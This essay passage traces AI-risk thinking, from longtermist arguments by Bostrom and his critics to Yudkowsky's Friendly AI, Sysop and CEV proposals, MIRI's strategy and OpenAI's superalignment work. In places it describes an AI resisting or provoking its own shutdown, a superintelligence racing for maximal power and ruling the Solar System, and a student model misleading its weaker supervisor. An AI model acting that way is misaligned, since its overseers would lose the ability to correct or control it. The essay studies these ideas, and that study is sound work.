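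Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. This is roughly METR's estimate with a fifth of the increase attributed to other causes. It put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. By their definition, this will have arrived when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

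They estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives February 2027. It gives a later date if they also assume that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May.

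The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from the same company. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November, and the model's authors have not settled on what went wrong. Such a large error is a reason to trust its next forecast less, even though the model was too cautious. If METR's low figure of 1.3 is right and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, the speed-up would be only 1.24-fold, which is within the range Greenblatt had predicted.

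The update also doesn't establish whether l/b is above 1. One of its methods, a toy model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep the loop accelerating, which amounts to assuming that l/b is above 1. The straight-line forecast is more informative here because it predicts a superhuman researcher in 2027 without any explosion.

Anthropic has partly accepted the conclusion. Its safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had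 met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Evidence available in 2026, including METR's measurements, supports the central idea of Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, that AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. Few people outside his circle took that idea seriously when he wrote. The measurements don't support his arithmetic, however, because the gains METR attributed to AI came from better methods rather than ever faster chips, and a large increase in research labour produced a much smaller increase in progress. The public figures give no sign of a single machine leaping ahead overnight, and one year in which the pace doubled is not enough to tell whether it will double again.

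The essay's four years begin when AIs can do the research without people, so they have not started yet either. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". If Lifland and colleagues are right, that will change in 2027.

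## Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and the size of the stakes

The Extropians wanted to settle space so that nothing would limit human growth. More promised in 1996 that moving there would "immensely enlarge the energy and resources accessible to our civilization". More (2000) later told the list that he had dropped "Boundless Expansion" as the name of the principle because some people thought it meant Extropians wanted to "pave over the universe".

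In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) turned this hope into a moral argument. He estimated how many people could live on the resources of space and counted every delay in reaching those resources as a loss of lives. People in the field now call them the cosmic endowment, meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could one day use.

In June 2002, a year before the philosophy journal *Utilitas* published "Astronomical Waste", Mark Walker invited the Extropians list, with More's permission, to comment on an online version (Walker 2002, *Practical CosmologyPapers*). The paper was part of a symposium Walker was running in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which he edited and which had previously been called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

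In another paper in the symposium, *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković supposed that an advanced civilisation would want as many moments of conscious experience as possible. Astronomers had recently found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which will eventually put distant galaxies out of reach. Ćirković concluded that colonisation had "better start early". Bostrom opened his own paper with a figure from Ćirković's but gave almost the opposite advice.

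### Lives lost per second

Bostrom limited his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He calculated it separately for minds running on computers and for ordinary humans.

| Step | Digital minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| People each star could support | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
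| People alive at once | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | About 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

The 10<sup>25</sup> comes from dividing the computing power that one star could supply, 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, by the roughly 10<sup>17</sup> that a human brain performs. The last row assumes that a life lasts about a century, or some three billion seconds. Bostrom rounds the digital figure up to 10<sup>29</sup>. Even on the biological estimate, each second of delay loses more than 200 times as many potential lives as there have been people in all of history.

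Most of the technical inputs came from the transhumanists' own reading. Bostrom took his figure for a star's computing output from Robert Bradbury's manuscript on "Matrioshka brains", which are star-sized computers, and relied on Drexler's *Nanosystems* for the technology. For the brain's processing power, he cited Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and himself. The reading list that More attached to his Principles included Drexler's book and an earlier one by Moravec.

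The digital estimate also depends on computers being able to have experiences. If they can't, those 10<sup>38</sup> lives are worth nothing. But Bostrom's argument works with any huge number, and the biological estimate is also huge.

More's ethics would not have led him to this argument. He rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole", and he wanted outer space to be for individuals who chose to go there. Bostrom wrote for utilitarians, who try to maximize total well-being. He added that others should accept much the same conclusion if they think that more good lives make the world better and that a life matters about equally whenever it is lived.

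### Why safety came before speed

Yudkowsky had counted 150,000 deaths for each day without a superintelligence, and Bostrom calculated a vastly greater loss from each day of delay. Bostrom granted that his argument seemed to make a utilitarian case for the greatest possible urgency, but he pointed out that a catastrophe could prevent colonisation altogether, which would be far worse than a delay.

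The sum is short. Suppose that humanity will be able to use the supercluster for a billion years if it gets there at all. Starting late by 1 per cent of that time, ten million years, loses 1 per cent of the value. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point gains at least as much. If the chance of success is now *p* and the resources last *T* years, the longest delay worth accepting for that extra point is

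0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01)

If *T* is a billion years, this gives the ten million years in Bostrom's paper when *p* is close to 1, and nearly twenty million when *p* is one half. A ten-year delay would be worth accepting if it cut the risk by as little as one in a hundred million.

The number of stars multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it does not appear in this formula. The preference for safety over speed depends only on how long the future could last. Bostrom needed the enormous population estimates for a different claim, that reducing existential risk matters more than helping the poor or the sick. He told utilitarians to make risk reduction "priority number one, two, three and four".

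Bostrom separately considered the person-affecting view, which holds that morality is about how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, so nobody is harmed by never being born. On this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He thought this very bad but comparable with poverty, hunger and disease, so a philanthropist could reasonably choose to work on any of them.

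That changes if some people now alive could live long enough to enjoy the settled universe. Given the poor record of technological forecasts, Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. They would gain enormously, but only if they were still alive when the technology arrived. Someone who cares only about people now alive must therefore weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before then, whereas Bostrom's utilitarian always puts safety first.

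### From Bostrom to longtermism

Some early readers took the paper as advice on charitable giving. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on a libertarian investor's blog, summarised it as a case for devoting philanthropy mainly to preventing extinction. The title phrase has since changed meaning. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, it now usually refers to what humanity would lose by never expanding into space, rather than by starting late. By 2015 Bostrom was presenting the argument at EA Global.

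Bostrom's argument became the core of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Shulman and Thornley set out the best-known version of the argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* It holds that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will probably be good, and that, other things being equal, it is better if more good lives exist. An event that prevented all those lives would therefore be an overwhelming loss. Nick Beckstead defended the priority of the far future in his 2013 doctoral thesis, and Toby Ord brought the idea to a wide readership in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2021, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that effects on the far future should usually decide what people do with their money and careers.

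These four were academic philosophers, and they could have reached the basic idea without the Extropians. In 1984, four years before the first issue of *Extropy*, Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. He held that the second would be many times worse, because of all the people who would never live. Bostrom mainly added the scale and the choice of dangers.

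The size of the future is an equally strong reason to prevent any catastrophe that would kill everyone, whether the cause is AI or an asteroid. Which danger to work on depends on how likely each one is and whether anyone can reduce it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, about 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might prevent any recovery. Longtermists who accepted figures like these had a strong reason to work on AI.

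### Tiny chances and people who don't exist

Bostrom's biological estimate gives 10<sup>23</sup> lives a century, or 10<sup>30</sup> over a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the world's present population. Anyone who judges actions by multiplying chances by outcomes should prefer this imperceptible cut to saving a billion people for certain. Philosophers call such reasoning fanaticism, and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with the method.

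*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities, and quotes Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. This answers only half of the objection, since a single donor or researcher still changes that chance very little. But a single voter is also very unlikely to change the result of an election, and thousands of people working on one problem may together change the odds noticeably. The objection shows that nobody should follow expected value in every case, but it is a weak argument against working on a risk of several per cent.

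Other critics deny that creating happy people is a benefit. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that people should make others happy but have no duty to create more happy people. If he was right, nobody is obliged to bring the 10<sup>30</sup> possible people into existence, and extinction is bad only because of the people who die and what they leave unfinished.

Bostrom described an awkward consequence of this position in a footnote. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people exist. Nobody alive in 2200 could then complain that today's pollution had made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born. Most people think polluters would be doing wrong anyway. Someone can accept that, though, and still doubt that failing to create 10<sup>30</sup> people is a tragedy. Philosophers haven't settled the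 matter, and a government can hardly justify spending taxes on the assumption that one side is right.

### Thorstad on high risk

The philosopher David Thorstad accepted the longtermists' ethics but disputed their calculations. In *High risk, low reward*, he argued that people who think humanity is in great danger should usually place less value on reducing that danger, because a species at constant high risk can't expect a long future.

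In his simplest model every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, but at 0.1 per cent it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose that someone halves this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent but leaves it at 20 per cent in every later century. Surviving this century is worth five centuries, this one and the four expected afterwards, so ten percentage points of survival are worth half a century. Halving a risk of 2 per cent is also worth half a century, because it adds one percentage point to the chance of a fifty-century future. No reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than one century. Bostrom would have waited ten million years for a reduction of one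 percentage point, which is worth five years of civilisation if the risk is always 20 per cent.

Even if the model includes growth, with each century's value rising with the square of its number, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of this century. At 20 per cent risk per century, humanity has about one chance in five billion of lasting ten thousand years, and crossing the supercluster would take millions of years.

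Thorstad found one good reply for longtermists, which is to suppose that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation might pass through a "time of perils" after inventing powerful technology and be fairly safe afterwards. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20 per cent a century until the dangerous period ends. The unit is the value of one century like the present.

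| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value is large only if the danger soon falls to almost nothing. Thorstad saw little reason to expect this. Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser and more united, but Thorstad calculated that uniting the largest countries under one government would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to its leaders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an economics researcher, had argued that richer societies would spend more on safety. Thorstad answered that the worst dangers come from new technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the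 Earth can also push one towards it.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to keep the expected future enormous. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the risk will soon fall almost to zero, the expected future is still about a hundredth the size of Bostrom's. This is correct, so the dispute becomes how likely lasting safety is. Thorstad could reasonably call one in a hundred a guess, though his critics could say the same of any much lower figure.

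Thorstad also set aside the route that matters most for AI, calling it too complicated for the paper. He mentioned in a footnote that a superintelligence might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under one authority able to control every other risk. Many AI safety researchers expect something like this, with a superintelligence that either destroys humanity or protects it from most other dangers. If they are right, the top row of the table is the relevant one. His argument works better against longtermists who expect a long series of separate dangers than against people who think one invention will decide whether humanity survives.

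### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) used the size of the future to question whether preventing extinction should come first. He assumed for illustration that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, its future will be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2 per cent of the best possible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the future as good as possible without changing the odds of survival would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent).

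The second gain is 36 times the first, but this comparison leaves out how hard each would be to achieve. MacAskill called that the strongest argument against his view and claimed only that the two kinds of work were roughly comparable. The 10 per cent is also much harder to estimate than a risk of extinction, since it depends on what makes a future good.

His proposals are still largely about AI. They include preventing a small group from using it to seize power, giving advanced systems good values as well as making them accept correction, and deciding in advance who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. Someone who cared only about people alive now would have much less reason to work on the last two questions.

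### AI safety without future generations

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't use the longtermist argument at all. They argue that if the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters in a democracy wouldn't accept that for long. They ask instead how much the American government should spend on reducing risk if it counted only the benefits to its own citizens and used its usual methods.

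They started from a 17 per cent chance this century of a disaster that kills at least five billion people, using Ord's figures for AI and pandemics and his estimate of 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Spread evenly, this gives an American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then priced a ten-year programme against all three dangers at under $400 billion and assumed that it would cut the risk for the decade by 0.1 percentage points:

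- That cut would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme's benefits would exceed its cost even if only they were counted. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

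AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme. On their most cautious assumptions, that spending would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Whether $10 billion would achieve this is a guess, but it doesn't depend on assumptions about other galaxies. If forecasts that superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027 are even roughly right, spreading the risk evenly over a century also understates the risk in the next decade.

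Many people who worry about AI now talk about their own lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, wrote of his prospects of reaching 65 "rather than being killed before then in an AI apocalypse". Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers who believe that claim have reason enough to object to building it, whatever they think about possible future people.

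### Bostrom's 2026 paper

Bostrom recognised in 2003 that people now alive also have a reason to want superintelligence, even if only their own interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantified that part of his argument. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, some 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposed, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

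If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it gives people more years on average whenever the risk that it kills everyone is below

1 − 40/1,400 = 97 per cent

The calculation treats a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life as worth slightly more than a certain 40, a gamble that hardly anyone would take. Bostrom added risk aversion in a later version of the model. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

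Waiting is a more realistic option. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. His formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
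| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Fast safety research soon removes most of the risk, while very slow research often reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur during a delay. Bostrom expected this research to go fastest just after developers had a system capable of superintelligence but before they released it widely, because they could then study the system itself. He therefore recommended moving quickly to that point and pausing there for some months or a few years, an approach he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by driving AI development into secret military projects.

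Haggstrom read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says that the person-affecting view is only one part of a more complicated ethics, and not the view he would endorse all things considered. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the best timing for future generations, but he put it off and wrote in a preface to the forum version that this work "might never get done".

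His two papers provide enough for a rough version of the missing calculation. If the risk of disaster is 5 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, then under the 2026 model, launching at once is best for people now alive. Someone who wanted humanity to get the most out of a billion years in space, and who saw no other danger in the meantime, would wait about 150 years. Supporters of a very long pause who think the risk is moderate must therefore either appeal to future generations or doubt that superintelligence would make people live so much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to do either, because they regard disaster as almost certain.

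## The Singularity Institute's plan to solve the problem by design

Bostrom's timing model treats safety research as gradually removing risk, whoever does it. The Singularity Institute's early plan was much more definite. A small team would write the first AI able to improve itself, give it benevolent goals, and let the resulting superintelligence deal with everything else, from nanotechnology to death. The institute later stopped trying to build advanced AI and focused on the safety problems, though Burden could not establish exactly when.

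The plan came out of the Extropians' circle. Yudkowsky (2001) sent a draft of its main text to the Extropians list for comment before the official launch, explaining that he was circulating it "in the community first". Drexler wrote one of the two endorsements at the front of the finished version.

### From seed AI to Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He ruled out any method that relied on keeping the AI stupid, deceived or locked up, because such methods would fail once it became more intelligent than its makers. He also rejected unbreakable rules like the robot laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, because he thought no rule would restrain an AI that had stopped wanting to be Friendly.

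The programmers would therefore start with a "seed AI", which could read and rewrite its own code, and teach it what they thought Friendliness meant. Yudkowsky's model for the mature AI was Martin Luther King. The AI would treat the programmers' statements as evidence about its goal, much as a scientist treats readings from an instrument that may be faulty. If the programmers had a prejudice they didn't know about, the AI should eventually find and remove it, even from its source code.

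The programmers would supervise the AI's early growth. One proposed safeguard was a counter of improvements that nobody had reviewed. Below 50,000, the AI would value further growth at +1,000, in arbitrary units. Above that, the value would drop to −100, and the AI would stop pursuing growth for its own sake and call the programmers. At 51,000, the value would drop to −10,000, and the AI would suspend itself until they arrived. But Yudkowsky wanted the supervised stage to be short, since a careless rival could overtake a team that waited too long.

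Once it passed the human level, the AI would become what he called the Transition Guide. He saw no good reason for it not to race "at maximum speed" to superintelligence and to as much physical power as it could get. He argued that power corrupts people because evolution gave them instincts for abusing it, and that an AI would lack those instincts unless somebody put them there.

He expected the Guide to become a "Sysop", a system operator for the whole Solar System. It would offer everyone a choice between staying on Earth and moving into a computer with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. Otherwise it would mostly leave people alone, but someone who tried to turn his own property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

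Yudkowsky preferred one Sysop to many independent superintelligences because he thought one of the many would eventually attack the rest of the world. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If one in 52 new superintelligences were an aggressor, the chance that no aggressor had appeared would fall below half after 36. A single Sysop could stop anyone from creating another independent superintelligence. He added that the AI should choose between the two arrangements, because the choice depended on facts the programmers did not know.

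Constitutions usually settle who owns what, who may use force and who can leave. Yudkowsky had views on these questions (he favored equal shares and no coercion, which most Extropians would have liked), but he expected a well-designed machine to settle them better than any political process. This is the field's clearest early case of technical solutionism, which means treating a partly political problem as one that the right engineering would solve.

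### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to say what the superintelligence should aim for. He began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

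A superintelligence would extend this to all of humanity and to much harder questions. It should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished" to be, and had matured together. Since nobody can predict such wishes perfectly, Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust a prediction:

- Spread is how unpredictable the person's future wish is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.
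- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now.

The AI would act where many people's predicted wishes agreed and few strongly opposed them. A firm, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, the project was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

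The proposal had one real political merit in that it would not let the programmers impose their own values on everyone else. But it gave people no way to object. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. He thought this rule applied to humans, who predict badly and like to meddle, and that a superintelligence needed different precautions. Burden points out that Yudkowsky also left open how much agreement is enough, and reads the proposal as more a design philosophy than a blueprint.

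A later result shows why the words "if we knew more" matter. If Alice and Bob jointly own an AI and disagree about the future, both may welcome a deal in which it favours whichever of them turns out to have predicted better, because each expects to be that person. The deal ends up serving only one of them. According to *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, the only way to remove this conflict between a deal that looks good to both and one that treats them equitably over time is to remove the difference in their beliefs. Yudkowsky's AI would do that by working out what both would want if they knew the same facts, but the real Alice and Bob would have to trust its answer.

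Yudkowsky discouraged debate about any of this. He compared it to planning the victory party before the revolution, because nobody yet knew how to make an AI keep to any goal. The team also had to finish before someone else "throws something together" that could improve itself but had no safe goal.

### Everyone, a majority or one team

*Creating Friendly AI* closed with a chapter on policy. In it, Yudkowsky marked regulation and "relinquishment" (giving up a technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. By selective support he meant choosing which technology should arrive first and speeding up its development, as his institute was doing.

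His case against regulation was mostly practical. He expected legislators to demand whatever sounded safest, such as unbreakable laws of robotics, and so enforce designs that would not work. He thought that even if there were a correct theory, no court could check whether a project had followed it. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Programmers who understood the idea would do so anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked organised. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the cleverest researchers.

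That argument now looks weak. People who are good at building AI don't necessarily care about safety, and he admitted that careless projects would have an advantage if computing power became very cheap. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. He also expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, which made it seem like little enough work for most teams to adopt voluntarily.

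Yudkowsky (2006) later generalized the argument in a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate.

| Strategy | Who must cooperate | Example | Yudkowsky's view of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone able to do the dangerous thing | Giving up AI altogether | Impossible |
| Majoritarian | Most members of a large group, such as a legislature | Slowing AI down by law | Possible, with decades of work and some luck |
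| Local | One group with enough talent and money | Building the first superintelligence and making it Friendly | Usually the most plausible, though here extremely hard technically |

He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is far easier than pushing through a global political change. He did think laws could help if AI developed slowly and no single careless project could destroy the world. Governments could then require researchers to report their safety strategies publicly, and punish those whose AIs did damage.

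But he thought a sudden jump in intelligence was more likely than not, and in that case the outcome would depend on whichever AI crossed the threshold first. Even if most projects were well behaved, they would offer no protection against a badly behaved one that got there before them, so only a local strategy could work in time. He added that preparing for a sudden jump should leave humanity no worse off if it never came, because people could then switch to a majoritarian strategy.

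The last step doesn't follow from what he had said about politics. If a majoritarian strategy takes decades, people who wait until they are sure that takeoff is slow will start decades late, though the technical work might still be useful.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competition for them. For this reason, they wrote, Friendly AI was the institute's "primary approach", though they also listed international cooperation among the research programmes they wanted others to take up. In October 2013 Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, still described its mission in much the same way. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem,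 "so our mission: just go do it". The strategy was to find people who could map out the theoretical problems, and to find the money to pay them.

### The late start of AI governance research

Carl Shulman, then associated with the institute, presented a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions at a conference in Spain in July 2009. In 2013 he, Armstrong and Bostrom published a mathematical model of a race between AI teams. Each team chooses how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, but the less careful the winner has been, the more likely a disaster is. Two bitter rivals who know they are equally skilled will each try to win by being slightly less careful than the other, until neither takes any care. In the model, more teams mean more danger, as expected. A less expected result is that teams can become more reckless as they learn more about each other's progress.

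Oxford and Cambridge set up a joint centre for AI strategy in 2015, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a separate governance group by 2018. In August 2018 Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led the group, published a research agenda that divided AI governance into the technical landscape (what AI will be able to do, and when), the politics (what companies and states will do about it) and ideal governance (what institutions people should want). By then older organisations were interested too. Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a report on coordination between great powers, names participants from MIRI, Oxford and Cambridge.

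About seventeen years passed between *Creating Friendly AI* and Dafoe's agenda. One possible reason is a faith in engineering that the founders brought from the Extropians. *Creating Friendly AI* supports this explanation, and so do some of the questions people asked later. For example, Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* asked whether Friendly AI research could be done on a seastead, a floating settlement outside any state's territory.

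Transhumanism in general can't have been the cause, however. Yudkowsky took his definition of existential risk from a 2002 paper in which Bostrom also called for a framework for international action and a readiness to use force, as a last resort, against a country that endangered everyone. In the same period, James Hughes was arguing that democratic governments should regulate dangerous technologies. Bostrom and Hughes were both leading transhumanists. If the institute inherited an attitude, it came from the movement's libertarian wing. Yudkowsky also had arguments about enforcement that people with other politics could accept.

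Another explanation is that before about 2015 there was nothing concrete to regulate. Nobody could inspect a superintelligence or say what one would look like, and governments would probably have ignored anyone who asked them to regulate it. This explains the lack of laws better than the lack of research. States banned orbital nuclear weapons in 1967 and blinding lasers in 1995, in both cases before anyone had used them in war. Scholars could have studied those agreements as models for AI at any time, as Shulman did.

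Some people also feared attracting the wrong kind of attention. One question that *AI Risk and Opportunity* takes from Muehlhauser's earlier work is which open problems are safe to discuss. The essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* calls for more study of how to avert such a race, but also warns that talking about it could make governments start one sooner. Yet the institute ran the Singularity Summits and told technologists that superintelligence was possible, so fear of publicity may explain some silence about arms races between states but can't explain much else.

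The institute's later history helps to separate the first two explanations. If it had only been waiting for something to regulate, it should have turned to policy at about the same time as Oxford did. It turned to policy only in 2023, five years after Dafoe's agenda and three years after giving up on its main technical project. That fits a group that put engineering first until the engineering failed, but ChatGPT could also explain the timing, because it had just made the public and politicians much more willing to listen. For the rest of the field, the lack of anything to regulate is probably the better explanation. A shortage of people also mattered. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that they were too few to do all the research they thought necessary.

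### How the institute judged its own programme

In 2004 Yudkowsky called it "relatively straightforward" in theory to make an AI keep a well-specified goal while it rewrote itself. The institute's researchers later found that even an off switch raised problems they could not solve. Burden describes their attempt to decide how much an AI should value being shut down. An AI that values it too little resists, while one that values it too much misbehaves so that people will press the switch. If the AI is exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go very well.

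This work was useful because it showed other researchers precisely what was hard, but it was far from a design for a superintelligence. In December 2020 MIRI announced that its main line of research, which it had begun in 2017 and mostly kept secret, had largely failed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time. In January 2024 the institute said it now put policy and public communication first, and it has since campaigned for a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

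Insiders still argue about whether the original plan was a mistake. In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one participant separates the race itself from the public warnings that went with it. He thinks the warnings probably brought dangerous AI closer but also helped to create the field of alignment, and he leans towards defending them because people whose lives are at risk should normally be told. The discussion also revisits the old alternative of producing more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection and letting them solve the problem. Yudkowsky had rejected human enhancement as the main route in his 2006 draft because he expected it to take too long. He compared it to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when building the aeroplane would be easier. AI has turned out to be easier to build than enhanced humans, as he predicted, but nobody has yet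 shown how to make it safe.

### Having AI do the alignment research

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the "ultimate safeguard" would be a Friendly AI more intelligent than any human. AI companies now have a more modest version of this idea. They want to build AI systems about as good as human alignment researchers, check them as well as people can, and have large numbers of them work out how to align the next, more capable generation. OpenAI made this an official goal in July 2023. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave it four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured.

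The companies could easily have thought of this without Yudkowsky. Anyone who expects AI to do research will expect it to do safety research too. The new plan also differs from the old one in that researchers have real systems to experiment on and don't have to get a superintelligence right at the first attempt, at least if progress is gradual.

The OpenAI team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger student. The team used a small model, comparable to GPT-2, to label training examples for GPT-4, and the labels contained many mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 still did about as well as models between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was much better than its teacher but worse than it would have done with correct labels. The method was less successful at teaching a model which chatbot answers people prefer. The results are encouraging about honest mistakes, but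 they are little evidence about a student that wants to mislead its teacher, because GPT-4 was not trying to.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the whole approach. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that people who don't know how to align a superintelligence can't tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Leike has replied that checking research is usually easier than doing it, and that the first automated researchers need not be superhuman. He is probably right about experiments that people can repeat, but his argument is less convincing for theories about systems that nobody has built, where human experts have disagreed for twenty years.

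Refusing to use AI for safety research would also be odd now that AI does so much other research. METR estimates that AI has helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic, so safety researchers working without it would fall behind. The plan becomes solutionism only if people expect it to replace decisions about how fast to develop AI. The history of OpenAI's own team shows why that would be a mistake. The team broke up in May 2024, less than a year after it started, when both leaders left, and Leike complained that it had struggled to get computing power.

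Suppose that a dangerous AI is four years of ordinary research away and a reliable way to align it is six years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the dangerous system arrives in 21 weeks and the solution in 31, so the solution is ten weeks late instead of two years. The best argument for the companies' plan is that waiting ten weeks is a much smaller sacrifice. But somebody still has to wait, and no company can safely do so unless its rivals are more than ten weeks behind or have agreed to wait as well.

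## From distrust of the state to pauses, treaties and bans

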